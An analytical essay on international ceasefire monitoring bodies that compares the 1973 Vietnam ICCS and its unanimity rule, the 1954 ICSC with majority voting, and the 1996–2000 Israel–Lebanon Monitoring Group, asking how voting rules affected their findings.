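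Under a rule that prevented the early vetoes, the commission might have investigated several hundred cases, though most of the fighting would still have gone unexamined. The 18,000 reported violations came to nearly a hundred a day, so each of the forty planned field teams would have had to resolve two or three a day to keep up. The 1,081 complaints came to only about one a week for each team, which officers could have managed with a helicopter and permission to land.

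The commission also faced obstacles that did not depend on a vote in Saigon, and travel was often the first. Some sites were accessible only by air, so the commission hired Air America, an airline with close links to the CIA. The PRG would not clarify the rules for flights over its territory, and some teams received no supplies for weeks as a result. At An Loc the members had to fend for themselves for 75 days. The Government of Canada also records that the South Vietnamese cooperated with the monitoring of weapons imports while the PRG did not, so the commission could not monitor them even-handedly.

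### The helicopters on the road to Lao Bao

The best-documented investigation concerned an attack on the commission itself. On Saturday 7 April 1973, two of its helicopters left Gio Linh, near the border with North Vietnam, to set up a team at Lao Bao, near South Vietnam's western border. PRG officers went with them, one to navigate from the lead helicopter. A missile destroyed that helicopter and killed all nine people aboard: two American pilots, a Filipino crewman, two Hungarians, a Canadian, an Indonesian and two PRG officers. McArthur reported from Saigon, in *2 U.S. Pilots Dispute Hanoi on Downing*, that ground fire forced down the second helicopter but everyone aboard survived.

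The PRG admitted that its side had shot down the helicopters, and called it an accident that happened because they had left the agreed route. If that was true, the gunners had mistaken them for intruders. The investigators had to establish where the helicopters had been, because if they had been on course, the PRG had fired on people to whom it had promised safe passage.

The team did not reach the site until several days later. In Ottawa, the opposition politician David Lewis complained that the combatants had refused to let the commission investigate the crash, and urged Canada to leave before the end of June. But by 12 April, investigators under Colonel Dedy Karsono of Indonesia had driven to the wreckage and back. The New York Times' *Truce Unit Says 2 Downed Craft Were Off Course* (1973) reported that they found both helicopters more than fifteen miles from the planned route, near a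 new road that branched off Route 9, the highway the pilots were supposed to follow. Karsono had "no doubt" that he had seen the real crash sites. The team gave local PRG officials a written statement that the helicopters had been far off course.

Butterfield (1973) reported two days later, in *U.S. Thinks Communists Moved Crashed Copters*, that the two surviving American pilots disagreed. They said they had noticed the new road, stayed on Route 9, and passed over the old American airstrip at Khe Sanh, beyond the junction. Commission officials confirmed that the pilots had radioed their position from there. American officials believed, partly from intelligence they declined to release, that the communists had lifted both wrecks with a large Soviet-made helicopter and put them down in a place that fit the PRG's story.

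The pilots also told McArthur that the communists had held the survivors for thirty hours and produced a paper that placed the attack on a different road. The commission's own officers signed it and advised the pilots to do the same. The pilots were not disinterested either, since they worked for Air America and the American embassy arranged their interview. It is unclear from the evidence which side was right about the route.

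This case completed the first two of the six steps from complaint to response, and at least part of the third. The commission opened an investigation, and a team reached the scene and put its observations in writing. Hungary had lost two officers, which may have helped. The investigation was weak because the accused party had controlled the site for days and then guided the investigators around it. If the Americans were right about the wrecks, the team endorsed a fabrication. A majority vote would hardly have prevented that, because the officer who had "no doubt" came from one of the two non-communist members.

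The gunners' motives remained unclear. The helicopters carried large white letters and bright green strips, and survivors reported that the shooting continued for several minutes after the second one landed. Butterfield also reported that commission officials at Can Tho, in the Mekong Delta, had heard from captured North Vietnamese soldiers who had never received orders to spare commission aircraft and did not think the ceasefire applied to them. The commission temporarily suspended all its flights. After gunners fired at two more of its helicopters on 2 May, some members proposed closing three field sites, according to The Washington Post. By threatening aircraft, a few soldiers with a missile launcher could keep inspectors out of a district more effectively than any delegate in Saigon could.

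### Forty investigations without the Poles and Hungarians

At Can Tho the Canadians tried working without unanimity. Manfred von Nostitz, the Canadian diplomat who ran the regional centre there, describes this in the collection by Lansdowne and colleagues. He had served on the previous commission and arrived determined not to wait for everyone's approval. Gauvin agreed in advance that von Nostitz could take up any request for an investigation without asking the Poles and Hungarians, provided the Indonesians were willing. Von Nostitz and his Indonesian counterpart, Lieutenant Colonel Eddie Sudrajat, carried out about forty investigations together, all of which the Poles and Hungarians boycotted.

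The Canadians published the forty violations they found, but none of these findings became an official document of the commission. The Polish and Hungarian delegates opposed the findings in Can Tho, and their superiors at headquarters blocked them. The investigating teams also did not qualify as teams under Article 9, because half their members were missing.

This is the closest thing in the record to an experiment in removing the veto from the early steps. Two willing members who ignored it could open cases, visit the sites and describe what had happened, and lost only the ability to issue their findings in the commission's name. The forty investigations in one of the seven regions also suggest that the other regions could have carried out many more than they did, though few had von Nostitz's advantages, which included six American helicopters and their crews during the first sixty days.

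Those advantages are also the reason to be careful with his findings. Von Nostitz writes warmly of the private briefing he received every Sunday from the South Vietnamese corps commander, and of weekend tennis with the American general in charge of the Delta. He thought Canada had joined to help its "American friends" out of a difficult position. He may still have investigated fairly, and it is easy to share his contempt for Polish and Hungarian delegates who denied that any North Vietnamese troops were in the South. But a reader in Hanoi had no reason to accept a report by two non-communist officers who travelled in American helicopters, and would have found one with a Polish signature harder to dismiss. The Can Tho investigations were more numerous but had less authority, and by von Nostitz's own account the attacks continued.

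The Indonesians were more independent than a count of communists and non-communists suggests. Sudrajat defied the Polish and Hungarian boycott forty times, while Karsono put his name to the PRG's version of the helicopter crash.

### Canada speaks out and leaves

Canadian officials called their approach the "open mouth policy". They told journalists what the commission could not agree on, rather than dissenting only in separate views forwarded to the signatories, and officers in the field could talk to the press as freely as Gauvin did in Saigon. Kelly attributes the policy to the behaviour of the Polish and Hungarian delegations, who in his judgement would do everything they could to prevent investigations of North Vietnam.

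The policy got around the veto on reports by making the reports less important. South Vietnamese leaders approved of it and told Sharp that what mattered was "to bring all points of view into the open". But the PRG, in a statement of 3 August 1973 quoted by Dai, accused Canada of an "unobjective and very partial stand". Speaking out therefore made it easier for one party to treat a commission member as an opponent, and that party may then deny the member access to its territory. It is hard to say whether Canada lost access for this reason, since PRG forces were already obstructing the whole commission.

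Canada initially agreed to serve for only sixty days. At the end of March it offered another sixty, plus a month to find a replacement, and in late May Sharp announced that it would leave by 31 July. Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973) recorded his reasons. He said that observers could help only if both sides had "genuinely entered into a spirit of conciliation", and that these two had not. He also complained that the Poles and Hungarians were supporting one side. He did not mention the unanimity rule in that statement, although he had every reason to dislike it.

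The timing also suited Canada. By then, as Kelly points out, the American troops and prisoners were home and Washington was preoccupied with Watergate, so Canada could leave without much fear of offending the United States. The British government drew a lesson similar to Sharp's. Baroness Tweedsmuir told the House of Lords on 5 June that Canada's decision showed that "only the parties directly concerned" could create the conditions for a lasting settlement (Hansard, 1973). On 28 June PRG forces seized two Canadian officers just east of Saigon and held them for seventeen days. The rest of the contingent flew out on 31 July.

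Iran, then an American ally under the shah (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025), replaced Canada, so the commission remained divided two against two. According to the same journal, the commission had stopped working after its first two months, but it lasted until Saigon fell on 30 April 1975. Article 18 set no end date for its work with the two South Vietnamese parties. That work was to end at the request of the government formed after national elections, which the two parties never held. Iran's 21 months are far less documented than Canada's six, and there is no sign that Iran changed how the Poles and Hungarians voted.

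### A partial success

Historians have usually called the commission a failure. Turcotte and MacFarlane (2025), in *Between Frustration and Success*, a study of the Canadian military's part in it, call it a "partial success". They do not dispute the lack of cooperation or the blurred mandate, but they count the commission's help to the United States as a success. Turcotte (2025), in *Your lads […] looked much like the reappearance of Jesus Christ to us*, a companion article, supports this view with evidence from the prisoner releases. Canadian observers supervised the return of 595 Americans and more than 32,000 Vietnamese captives, and Turcotte argues that helping the United States was a priority for them.

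He is right that the releases belong in the record. The same four members, bound by the same unanimity rule, observed thousands of handovers in two months without deadlock. Observers at a handover only had to check names against a list, not decide who had broken the Agreement. But the commission deserves limited credit, because both sides had their own reasons to complete the exchange. The observers made it smoother and more dignified, but it would probably have gone ahead without them.

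It is also odd to judge a commission that was supposed to be neutral by how well it served the United States. That service explains why Canada could regard its six months on the commission as worthwhile while the PRG regarded them as partisan. Civilian detainees, whose release did nothing for Washington, fared much worse. The Government of Canada reports that only a small percentage of them came home, because both Vietnamese sides wanted to get as much propaganda as they could from the releases.

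### Would another voting rule have helped?

The charge that unanimity paralysed the commission is partly true. Two members used the rule to block investigations before they began and to keep finished ones from becoming reports. But a more permissive voting rule might still not have produced findings, because of who the members were.

| Votes needed for a finding | Against North Vietnam or the PRG | Against South Vietnam or the United States |
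|---|---|---|
| All four | Hungary and Poland must both agree | Canada and Indonesia must both agree |
| Three of four | Hungary or Poland must agree | Canada or Indonesia must agree |
| Two of four | Canada and Indonesia are enough | Hungary and Poland are enough |

Drafters who dislike vetoes usually propose something like the three-of-four rule. On this commission, it would have required one communist vote instead of the two that unanimity required. That would have been an improvement if Hungary and Poland might have voted differently from each other, but Gauvin, von Nostitz and Sharp all describe the two delegations as acting together. They did so about forty times in the Delta.

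Requiring only two of the four votes would have broken the deadlock, but it would have allowed contradictory official findings. Canada and Indonesia could have found that the PRG attacked a village, while Hungary and Poland found that Saigon had staged the attack. A casting vote for the chair would have done little better, since the chairmanship rotated and the verdict would have depended on which country held it that month.

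Smaller changes to the protocol might have achieved more. If a party's request had opened an investigation automatically, as Gauvin read Article 2, there would have been no vote on whether to begin. If the members who turned up had counted as a valid team, a side that boycotted an investigation would have lost only its chance to comment. With both changes, the signatories would have received far more evidence, even under the same unanimity rule for reports. Can Tho shows roughly how this would have worked, including its main defect. The parties would still have decided whom to let in, so investigators would have learned most about the areas held by the side that welcomed them.

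More evidence might not have changed anyone's behaviour. Saigon and Hanoi both preferred fighting for territory to the ceasefire lines, and the great powers backing them already knew a good deal about the violations. In its note of April 1973, the United States gave a count of artillery pieces made without the commission's help, but the guns stayed in place.

This commission probably could not have been created with a stronger rule, either. Kelly writes that North Vietnam would not accept an effective commission in 1973 any more than it had in 1954, and that the Americans did not press the point because they wanted an agreement that let them leave. By Kelly's account, the unanimity rule and the even split came from the same bargain. A fifth member from neither camp could have broken the ties, but Hanoi would have had to agree to one. It had accepted such a member in 1954, when India chaired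 the three-member commission for Vietnam.

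## The 1954 Vietnam commission, which could report by majority

The International Commission for Supervision and Control (ICSC), which Hanoi accepted in 1954, monitored the ceasefire that ended France's war in Vietnam. Its members were Canada, Poland and India, which chaired it and belonged to neither camp. The commission lasted until 1973. It shared two members with the ICCS and handled many of the same complaints about troops and weapons in the same country, but it could settle most questions by two votes to one. If unanimity caused the failure of 1973, the older commission should have done noticeably better.

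### What two votes could decide

The commission's rules come from the *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954), available in "The World and Japan" Database. The French and North Vietnamese commands signed it at Geneva on 20 July 1954. It divided Vietnam provisionally near the 17th parallel, gave each side 300 days to move its forces into its own zone, banned new bases, and allowed new troops and weapons only as replacements. Elections to reunify the country were due in July 1956.

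Under Article 41, the commission adopted its recommendations by majority, and the chairman's vote was decisive if the votes were divided. Majority voting covered most violations, such as an illegal arms shipment or reprisals against people who had fought for the other side. Article 42 required unanimity for decisions on violations that might restart the war, which it defined as a refusal to move troops as planned or an armed intrusion into the other side's zone, waters or airspace. The commission also had to be unanimous to propose amendments to the agreement or to reduce its own activities.

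One member could not block a report, even on an armed intrusion. If the three members disagreed, Article 43 required them to send "a majority report and one or more minority reports" to the governments of the Geneva Conference. If a North Vietnamese battalion had crossed the line in 1955 and Poland had voted against saying so, the commission would have had no decision to put to Hanoi. But the other governments would still have received a report against Hanoi backed by two of the three members. Under the 1973 rules, the same vote would have produced only the members' separate views.

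The earlier steps were also fairly open. Either party could request an investigation, and the commission could start one on its own initiative. If members of an inspection team disagreed, each submitted separate conclusions. Access was the weak point, because mobile teams could move freely only near the frontiers, the coast and the demarcation line. Elsewhere they needed the agreement of the local command, so the accused party could lawfully refuse a visit across much of the interior.

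### Did unanimity hamstring it?

The treaty did not require the 1954 commission (the ICSC) to be unanimous in all its major decisions, though two sources describe the requirement too broadly. The Government of Canada writes that a requirement for unanimity "had hamstrung the ICSC", and Kelly, introducing the collection by Lansdowne and colleagues, mentions a requirement of unanimity for all the commission's major decisions. The Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control (ICSC)*, a summary of the mission, notes that team reports were supposed to be unanimous but that members could submit minority reports. Kelly also describes a major report that the commission issued over Poland's dissent.

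The Canadians still had some reason to remember it this way. Armed infiltration from North to South, the violation that concerned them most, fell under Article 42. The commission's internal procedure also favoured agreement. Jasica (1966), in *Den internasjonale kontrollkommisjonen i Vietnam*, explains that three committees prepared its work and that a committee's decision was binding only if it was unanimous. Otherwise the question went to the three heads of delegation, so one dissenter could delay a case but not stop it.

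Canada's main difficulty was that it needed India's vote and often could not get it. To a Canadian delegate, losing by two votes to one felt much like a Polish veto, since neither produced a finding. Canadian officials who served on both commissions may have blamed the 1973 unanimity rule for frustrations that came from the 1954 commission.

### Two useful years

Kelly thinks the commission worked reasonably well in its first year because both parties wanted it to. France wanted to leave, and the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that had defeated the French, saw the French departure as the first step towards reunification. By Jasica's figures, about 126,000 troops on the French side moved south, while 130,000 soldiers, officials, freed prisoners and relatives moved north. Technicians from the three member countries helped settle which public installations the French could remove. The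 transfer of Hanoi then took two days, and that of the port of Haiphong took eight hours.

The agreement also let civilians choose which zone to live in. A commission team found about 10,000 people in and around the cathedral at Phat Diem, waiting to leave the North. The commission asked the authorities to help, and they supplied food and medicine. Within ten days, 8,268 people had left.

The commission found that North Vietnam had violated the right to move twice and failed to cooperate properly with its teams five times. According to Jasica, the authorities punished those responsible in four of the seven cases and corrected the violation in all seven. The commission's findings could evidently change behaviour, at least while Hanoi valued the agreement. Hanoi expected to win the elections planned for 1956 and had little reason to jeopardise them over a few obstructive local officials.

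Sources disagree about how much obstruction the commission missed. Jasica, a lawyer who served in the Polish delegation for nearly four years, argues that it was wrong to call conditions in the North unsatisfactory. Jasica infers this from how few people left after the commission persuaded the parties to extend the deadline for moving: only 4,749 of the 892,876 who went south. But the number would also have been low if officials were preventing people from leaving. James "Si" Taylor, a Canadian diplomat who arrived in July 1955, recalls in the collection by Lansdowne and colleagues that his delegation thought at least 1.5 million would have gone if they had been free to. The delegation could not travel outside Hanoi without permission, so its estimate is not much firmer than Jasica's inference.

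### The findings against Saigon

The last French forces left in April 1956, so one of the two parties to the ceasefire was gone. The South Vietnamese government had not signed the agreement and refused to accept legal responsibility for it, although it promised practical cooperation. The planned elections never took place.

The commission nevertheless issued many findings. Jasica counts 58 violations by South Vietnam of the ban on new troops and 70 of the ban on new weapons between 1954 and 1960, as well as 49 cases of reprisals up to January 1959. The total of 177 is far more than the ICCS ever agreed on. Canada was willing to vote against the South, so some of these findings did not need majority voting. The totals don't show how many would have passed if every member had held a veto.

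Saigon mostly ignored the commission. The commission counted 2,002 American military personnel who had arrived by 1958 and only 1,243 who had left, and it asked that the other 759 leave immediately. An American mission that had come to recover military equipment, supposedly for a short time, stayed for more than three years despite the commission's protests and then merged into the permanent advisory group. In November 1956 Saigon announced that it would no longer answer complaints about reprisals. The commission's three members unanimously rejected this position, with no effect. South Vietnamese liaison officers also demanded a day or two of notice for inspections that were supposed to begin within half an hour.

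The record looks extremely one-sided. Jasica writes that the commission never registered a violation by the North. He must mean violations of the military clauses, because he himself lists the seven findings against the North on civilian movement and cooperation. He adds that inspectors always had much more freedom in the North than in the South. Taylor remembers nearly the opposite. He says that for the headquarters staff in Hanoi "it was like being in prison", although the officers on the teams could move within their regions.

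Taylor also explains why complaints about reprisals came overwhelmingly from Hanoi. Its intelligence service learned of arrests in the South and filed thousands of claims, whereas people in the North rarely dared to protest. If Saigon did hear of a case there, the northern authorities would reply that the prisoner was an arsonist, and the inquiry would end. As with Saigon's complaints in 1973, the imbalance does not show which side committed more violations.

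Thakur (1980), in *Peacekeeping and foreign policy*, counted the commission's decisions up to 1965 and warned of a related distortion. If a party refused an investigation into many complaints, the commission might make a single decision about the refusal, which would count only once against that party. A party that refused inspectors could therefore have fewer decisions against it than one that admitted them.

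### India's vote

Canada and Poland seldom agreed on anything that mattered to the Cold War, so India usually cast the deciding vote. Kelly reports that Canadian diplomats who served with the Poles had trouble recalling any Polish vote against North Vietnam. Brosnan concludes in a 1975 thesis, *The International Control Commission for Vietnam*, that India sided with Poland more often than with Canada over the commission's life, but sided with Canada on important decisions that affected the South's ability to maintain its security.

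Canadian officials were bitter about this. They thought India sought compromise for its own sake when the evidence justified a firmer position against Hanoi. Kelly suggests that India expected the Viet Minh to reunify the country eventually and did not want to provoke its future neighbour. After India's war with China in the autumn of 1962, it also wanted the goodwill of the Soviet Union, Hanoi's other main backer.

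Indians described their role differently. Thakur quotes the diplomat Krishna Menon telling a 1961 conference on Laos that the three members represented "the different points of view, and ideologies, or alignments" in the world. On this view, India was a third party with its own policy, not a judge. Brosnan likewise stresses that India had to be seen to be non-aligned. A member in that position might reasonably balance its votes over time, which would serve its diplomacy better than the accuracy of any single finding.

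Under majority rule, therefore, neither Poland nor Canada could block a finding alone. India had something close to a veto, because no finding could pass without its vote when the other two disagreed.

### The Special Report of June 1962

By 1959 Hanoi was directing an insurgency in the South and had begun building the Ho Chi Minh trail, the supply network that ran mostly through Laos. In December 1961 the United States greatly increased its military aid to Saigon. The commission reported on both in its Special Report of 2 June 1962.

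According to Jasica, all three members agreed that South Vietnam had broken the ceasefire agreement by bringing in American troops and equipment and by entering what amounted to a military alliance. Only India and Canada found that the North had broken it too. A British diplomatic note, printed in Hansard (1962), summarised their finding that there was enough evidence to show "beyond reasonable doubt" that North Vietnam had sent armed men and weapons into the South to attack the government there, and had let its own territory be used as a base for the campaign. Article 42 required unanimity for this kind of accusation, but the commission issued the majority's version anyway, with a Polish dissent and an Indian reply to it.

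Jasica gives three objections to the finding against Hanoi. First, the Polish delegation regarded the fighting as a civil war inside South Vietnam, and so outside the agreement. Second, an investigation in the South would have taken place without the accused party there to defend itself. Third, the majority had relied on its members in the legal committee and promised a detailed report that had still not appeared four years later.

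The first objection fails if Hanoi was sending soldiers and weapons, and Kelly's account makes clear that it was. The second has some force, though Hanoi's denial of any involvement weakens it. The third was a good objection, but Hanoi's friends could make it only because India had blocked publication of the evidence. Kelly writes that the Canadians and Indians completed a legal report on northern subversion in 1963, and that India then refused for two years to agree to its release. Canada's finding was correct in substance, but because Poland was opposed, Canada could not publish the evidence for it without India's consent.

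No single member of the commission could suppress the Special Report, but Britain and the Soviet Union, the co-chairmen of the Geneva Conference, decided whether reports were circulated and published, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1968). Britain proposed that both publish the report on 21 June. When Moscow did not reply, Britain published it alone on 25 June, a delay of four days. The American State Department published its own edition on 2 July and included the Polish dissent, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

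Both camps then used the half that suited them. Britain argued that American aid was a response to northern subversion. It mentioned Saigon's violations briefly and left out the alliance. In its reply of 2 July, also in Hansard (1962), the Soviet Union pointed to that omission. It accepted the findings that all three members had supported but rejected the majority findings and endorsed the Polish statement instead. This was the one occasion on which the difference between a unanimous finding and a majority finding clearly mattered in diplomacy.

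Britain also wanted the co-chairmen to ask both Vietnamese governments to cooperate again, and suggested handling complaints about subversion faster and stationing mobile teams on the borders. Moscow did not respond to the appeal for cooperation. Edward Heath, who answered for the Foreign Office in the Commons, was asked there whether he would seek to recall the Geneva Conference. He said no, arguing that the problem would be solved if North Vietnam ended its campaign.

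Kelly concludes that the report made no difference on the ground. Infiltration and American aid both continued. The commission could not have verified a change anyway, because South Vietnam had persistently denied it the right to inspect since December 1961, as a member of Parliament noted, citing the report (Hansard 1962). The commission had protested to both governments in April about their lack of cooperation. Two votes were enough to issue a finding against either government, but a finding did not oblige them to admit inspectors.

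### The bombing reports of February 1965

In February 1965 the United States began bombing targets in North Vietnam. This time India voted with Poland, and the two submitted a special report on the raids. Canada attached a minority statement. Kelly writes that Canada did not condone the attacks but argued that they had to be seen in the context of North Vietnam's campaign against the South.

Canada had spent two years trying to get its evidence of that campaign released. Now, like Poland in 1962, it could add an explanation but could not stop the report. Under unanimity, Poland could have blocked the 1962 finding against Hanoi, and Canada could have blocked the 1965 report on American bombing. Delegates who wanted majority rule to overcome the other side's veto would have had to give up their own.

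The report had no restraining effect. The following month the United States started a sustained bombing campaign and landed 3,500 Marines at Da Nang. The commission also lost most of its ability to observe the North. After the bombing began, Hanoi asked it to withdraw its teams, saying it could no longer guarantee their safety, and a second special report, dated 27 February, dealt with their departure. The request may have been sincere, given the danger, but it also suited a government that was moving troops south.

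### What the majority rule added

The 1962 report offers a fairly clean comparison because the same three members dealt with both accusations at the same time. Only the finding against South Vietnam would have passed under unanimity. Majority rule put on the public record an accurate accusation against North Vietnam that one member would otherwise have blocked. In 1965 it did the same for a report on American bombing that Canada would not sign as it stood.

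Neither document stopped what it described, but governments could quote the commission in their arguments with each other instead of relying only on their own intelligence. Four years after the 1962 finding, the publisher's note on the back of Jasica's booklet called it famous and said that people often cited it as proof of infiltration and as a basis for American involvement. They cited it this way even though the report had also condemned the American involvement.

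The comparison with 1973 is harder because the ICSC differed in more than its voting rule. It had an odd number of members and a neutral chair, India, and during its first two years it supervised parties who wanted most of the agreement carried out. Majority voting among Canada, Indonesia, Hungary and Poland would not have reproduced India's role. The ICSC's record does rule out the idea that the Vietnamese parties would have complied if a commission had been able to outvote the Poles, because the ICSC did outvote them and the parties kept fighting.

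### From Geneva to Paris

The 1973 negotiators kept several parts of the 1954 arrangement, including inspection teams drawn from every member and a party's right to request an investigation. The rules for handling disagreement changed most, as a comparison with the text in the Department of State Bulletin shows.

| | ICSC, 1954 | ICCS, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Canada, India, Poland | Canada, Hungary, Indonesia, Poland |
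| Chair | Always India | Rotated |
| Finding on an ordinary violation | Two of three | All four |
| Finding on an armed intrusion | All three | All four |
| Default on an armed intrusion if they disagreed | Majority and minority reports | Separate views, not reports of the commission |
| Governments receiving the documents | Members of the Geneva Conference, in practice through Britain and the Soviet Union | The signatories, who were to forward them |

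Canada's demands in 1973 came from its experience on the old commission. It wanted a continuing political authority because it had seen the two co-chairmen fail to act jointly on the 1962 report. It made only a short initial commitment to the ICCS because it had found the old commission very hard to leave. When Blair Seaborn, its representative in Vietnam, pressed for withdrawal in 1965, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and both Vietnams all wanted Canada to stay. Taylor remarked that it is "almost impossible to kill an international organization". By the late 1960s a third of Canada's diplomats had served in Indochina.

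India did not return for the 1973 commission. It had upgraded its relations with Hanoi to full ambassadorial level while keeping only a consulate in Saigon, and Thakur notes that Saigon was angry about this by 1972. India had also voted against Hanoi in 1962. Both sides had seen the neutral member vote against them, which probably made it harder to agree on another neutral with a deciding vote.

North Vietnam had the clearest interest in changing the decision rule. The old rules had allowed two members to issue a public finding in 1962 that it was waging war in the South, and it still had troops there in 1973. Kelly does not connect the unanimity clause specifically to the 1962 report, so the link is an inference from Hanoi's interests. But under the new text, Canada and Indonesia could not issue such a finding in the commission's name on their own.

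## The Israel–Lebanon Monitoring Group, 1996 to 2000

From 1996 to 2000, Israel and Lebanon sat on the Israel–Lebanon Monitoring Group with Syria, the United States and France. All five had to agree before the group could name a culprit, so Israel and Lebanon could each veto findings about their own side, as the warring parties could in the JMCs. Yet both repeatedly allowed such findings.

### Rules for a limited war

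Israel and an allied militia, the South Lebanon Army (SLA), occupied a strip of Lebanon about nine miles wide, which Israel called its security zone. Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran and Syria, fought them there and sometimes fired rockets into Israel. On 11 April 1996 Israel began a seventeen-day bombardment, Operation Grapes of Wrath. Israeli artillery hit a UN base at Qana where civilians had taken refuge, killing about 100 people (Frey 1997, *The Israel-Lebanon Monitoring Group*). The American and French foreign ministers then travelled between Jerusalem and Damascus until the governments accepted an unsigned text.

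The *Israel-Lebanon Ceasefire Understanding* (1996) took effect on 27 April and contained four rules. Armed groups in Lebanon would not attack Israel with any weapon. Israel and its allies would not fire at civilians or civilian targets in Lebanon. Neither side would target civilians, or launch attacks from populated areas or from industrial and electrical installations. Both kept the right of self-defence, provided they did not break the other rules.

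Hezbollah could therefore keep attacking Israeli soldiers in the security zone, and Israel could fire back. A legal review, *The Practice and Case Law of Israel* (1998), objects to the word "ceasefire" because the parties had agreed only on how to fight. This limited agreement made violations easier to admit than in Vietnam, because a government could concede that its shell had hit a village without giving up a military position or a claim to land.

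The rules were clearest at the border, since any rocket that landed in Israel broke the first one. Inside Lebanon, the two sides disagreed about who counted as a civilian and what counted as launching an attack from a village. Frey quotes a private letter to Israel of 30 April 1996 in which the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, took the view that the ban on such attacks also covered armed groups using populated areas as bases.

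### From complaint to statement

The five governments did not settle the group's procedure until July, after what J. Weekly described as repeated failed meetings. Either Israel or Lebanon could open a case on its own by submitting a complaint within 24 hours. The chair had to send the complaint to the other members at once and call a meeting to be held within three days.

American and French diplomats alternated as chair every six months and worked from Cyprus. The group met at the UN peacekeeping force's headquarters in Naqoura, southern Lebanon. Military officers led the Israeli, Lebanese and Syrian delegations, and the Israeli one included an operations officer and a military lawyer. According to Lebanese sources quoted by Frey, the Lebanese and Syrians spoke only to the chair, never directly to the Israelis.

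The members first discussed whether a complaint needed checking on the ground, and could send a team to do so. They then wrote a report. Article 3.E of the group's protocol, quoted in *The Practice and Case Law of Israel*, provided that "if there is unanimity among the members", the report would "identify the party responsible". Without unanimity, it could still describe the discussion. *Friday, July 12, 1996*, a chronology from the Institute for Palestine Studies, gives the rule as consensus, which would still have given each member a veto.

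The veto in the Monitoring Group covered less than the one in the ICCS, where two members could stop a complaint before anyone investigated it. At Naqoura the accused government could not prevent the complaint or the meeting. It could argue against sending a team and refuse to accept blame, but the group could still publish a statement setting out both sides' accounts. The group could not impose penalties. If a dispute continued, foreign ministers were to consult.

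The group also kept its internal reports confidential and released a separate public statement, so the delegations could discuss what their own forces had done without all of it becoming public.

### The farmer, the soldiers on leave and the school bus

On 16 July 1997 the group took up four complaints, two from each side. One concerned a Lebanese farmer killed by Israeli tank fire. The Lebanese delegate argued that the area had been free of military activity and that the shot was deliberate. The Israeli delegate apologised and explained that the crew had mistaken the farmer for a member of an armed group. Israel did not use its veto, and the group concluded that the killing was a violation whatever the crew had intended.

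Lebanon also accepted findings against its side at that meeting. A Katyusha rocket fired by an armed Lebanese group had injured a Lebanese civilian, and another had landed in Israel without hurting anyone. The Lebanese delegate defended both attacks, saying that the first had been aimed at a military target and linking the second to Israeli attacks on civilians. The monitoring group nevertheless called the first an unintentional violation and the second a violation. JTA's *Lebanon Monitoring Group Cites Israel and Hezbollah* (1997), a news agency report, described the group's statement as strongly worded.

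Three months earlier the group had failed to agree on whether an attack that killed two soldiers on leave and seriously wounded a third person was a violation. Israel argued that soldiers on leave were civilians. Lebanon replied that there had been no violation because the attackers had aimed at a vehicle carrying two members of the forces cooperating with Israel and an associate of theirs. The dispute was about the meaning of "civilian", so a visit to the scene could not have settled it. According to Frey, the members could agree only that such discussions were useful.

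Other statements recorded partial agreement. The table draws on Frey's summaries and, for 1998, on a statement quoted in *The Practice and Case Law of Israel*.

| Statement | What the members agreed | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 1996 | Israeli artillery had caused the injuries in a Lebanese village | Why it had fired |
| 24 April 1997 | Such discussions were useful | Whether soldiers on leave were civilians |
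| 1 May 1997 | Two machine-gun rounds had hit a school bus | Who had fired them |
| 17 July 1997 | Israeli tank fire had killed a farmer, in violation of the rules | Whether the crew had meant to kill a civilian |
| 12 January 1998 | Nothing about the incident itself | Whether there had been any shelling |

The October 1996 statement identified who had fired but did not call the shelling a violation. It was therefore not strictly a finding, though it still gave outsiders an agreed fact. They learned less in the school bus case, but they did learn that the bus had been hit, and nobody could deny that afterward.

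### Six hundred complaints

The main study of the group is Waldman's *Arbitrating Armed Conflict* (2003), for which Waldman interviewed participants confidentially and collected the group's public statements. Michael Reisman, a Yale law professor commenting on the book, counts 103 meetings and 607 complaints in about four years, or nearly six complaints a meeting. The State Department's *1998 Press Statements*, an index, lists 17 statements by the group from June to December 1998, about one every twelve or thirteen days.

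Reisman writes that the group "resolved" the 607 complaints, but some of its statements only reported a disagreement. Frey summarises 22 statements up to September 1997, and according to his summaries, the group called something a violation in only five of them. His list may be incomplete. He records no statement on 16 December 1996, but JTA reported the next day that Israel had welcomed a decision by the group blaming Beirut for a rocket attack.

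Waldman treats the group as a kind of court, whose statements built up case law on terms such as "civilian" and "civilian populated area". *The Practice and Case Law of Israel* describes its meetings as informal, pragmatic and non-legalistic, and notes that its decisions were not binding. The second description seems closer to how the group worked, because the party accused of a violation could veto the finding, which no court allows. The members negotiated over a shared account of what had happened, though under written rules and with increasing reference to their own earlier statements.

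### Why the governments accepted blame

In January 1997 Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, predicted that "unanimity means that there will be no denunciation", because neither Israel nor Lebanon would denounce itself. On 18 February Israeli shelling hit three villages and killed a Lebanese woman. Two days later the group condemned the shelling, in what Frey calls its first outright condemnation of a party.

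Meeting quickly helped in such cases. Craters and witnesses' memories were still fresh, and a government under pressure to retaliate could tell its public that a decision was coming. A Lebanese newspaper observed that the parties waited for the group's report after each incident. But in October 1996 the members spent five days on a single complaint and still could not agree on why Israel had fired. Meeting quickly also did not help them settle whether a soldier on leave was a civilian.

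The wording of the monitoring group's statements made blame easier to accept. They attributed attacks to "an armed Lebanese group", so the Lebanese government could accept a finding without admitting that it had done anything itself. Israel could do the same when the SLA was responsible. In August 1997 the monitoring group condemned the SLA's shelling of Sidon as "a grave violation" and called on Israel to prevent such attacks. That month it also described as "unintentional" a violation in which Israeli air strikes killed two civilians and wounded seven, though it still held Israel responsible for how it had carried out the strikes.

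Wording cannot be the whole explanation, since Israel's own tank crew had killed the farmer. The group also took complaints from both sides together, which probably mattered too. All three statements that found violations in July and August 1997 found them on both sides. The same Lebanese newspaper wrote that the group let each party "score points against the other". A delegate who vetoed the finding against his own side risked losing the one against his opponent. In the ICCS, nearly all the complaints came from one side, so delegates had few findings to trade.

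At least one finding cannot be explained as a trade. In January 1997 the group considered a single Israeli complaint, about a rocket fired across the border, and Lebanon let the group find a violation. The rule was clear in that case, and the Lebanese government could respond that it was doing all it could to ensure compliance.

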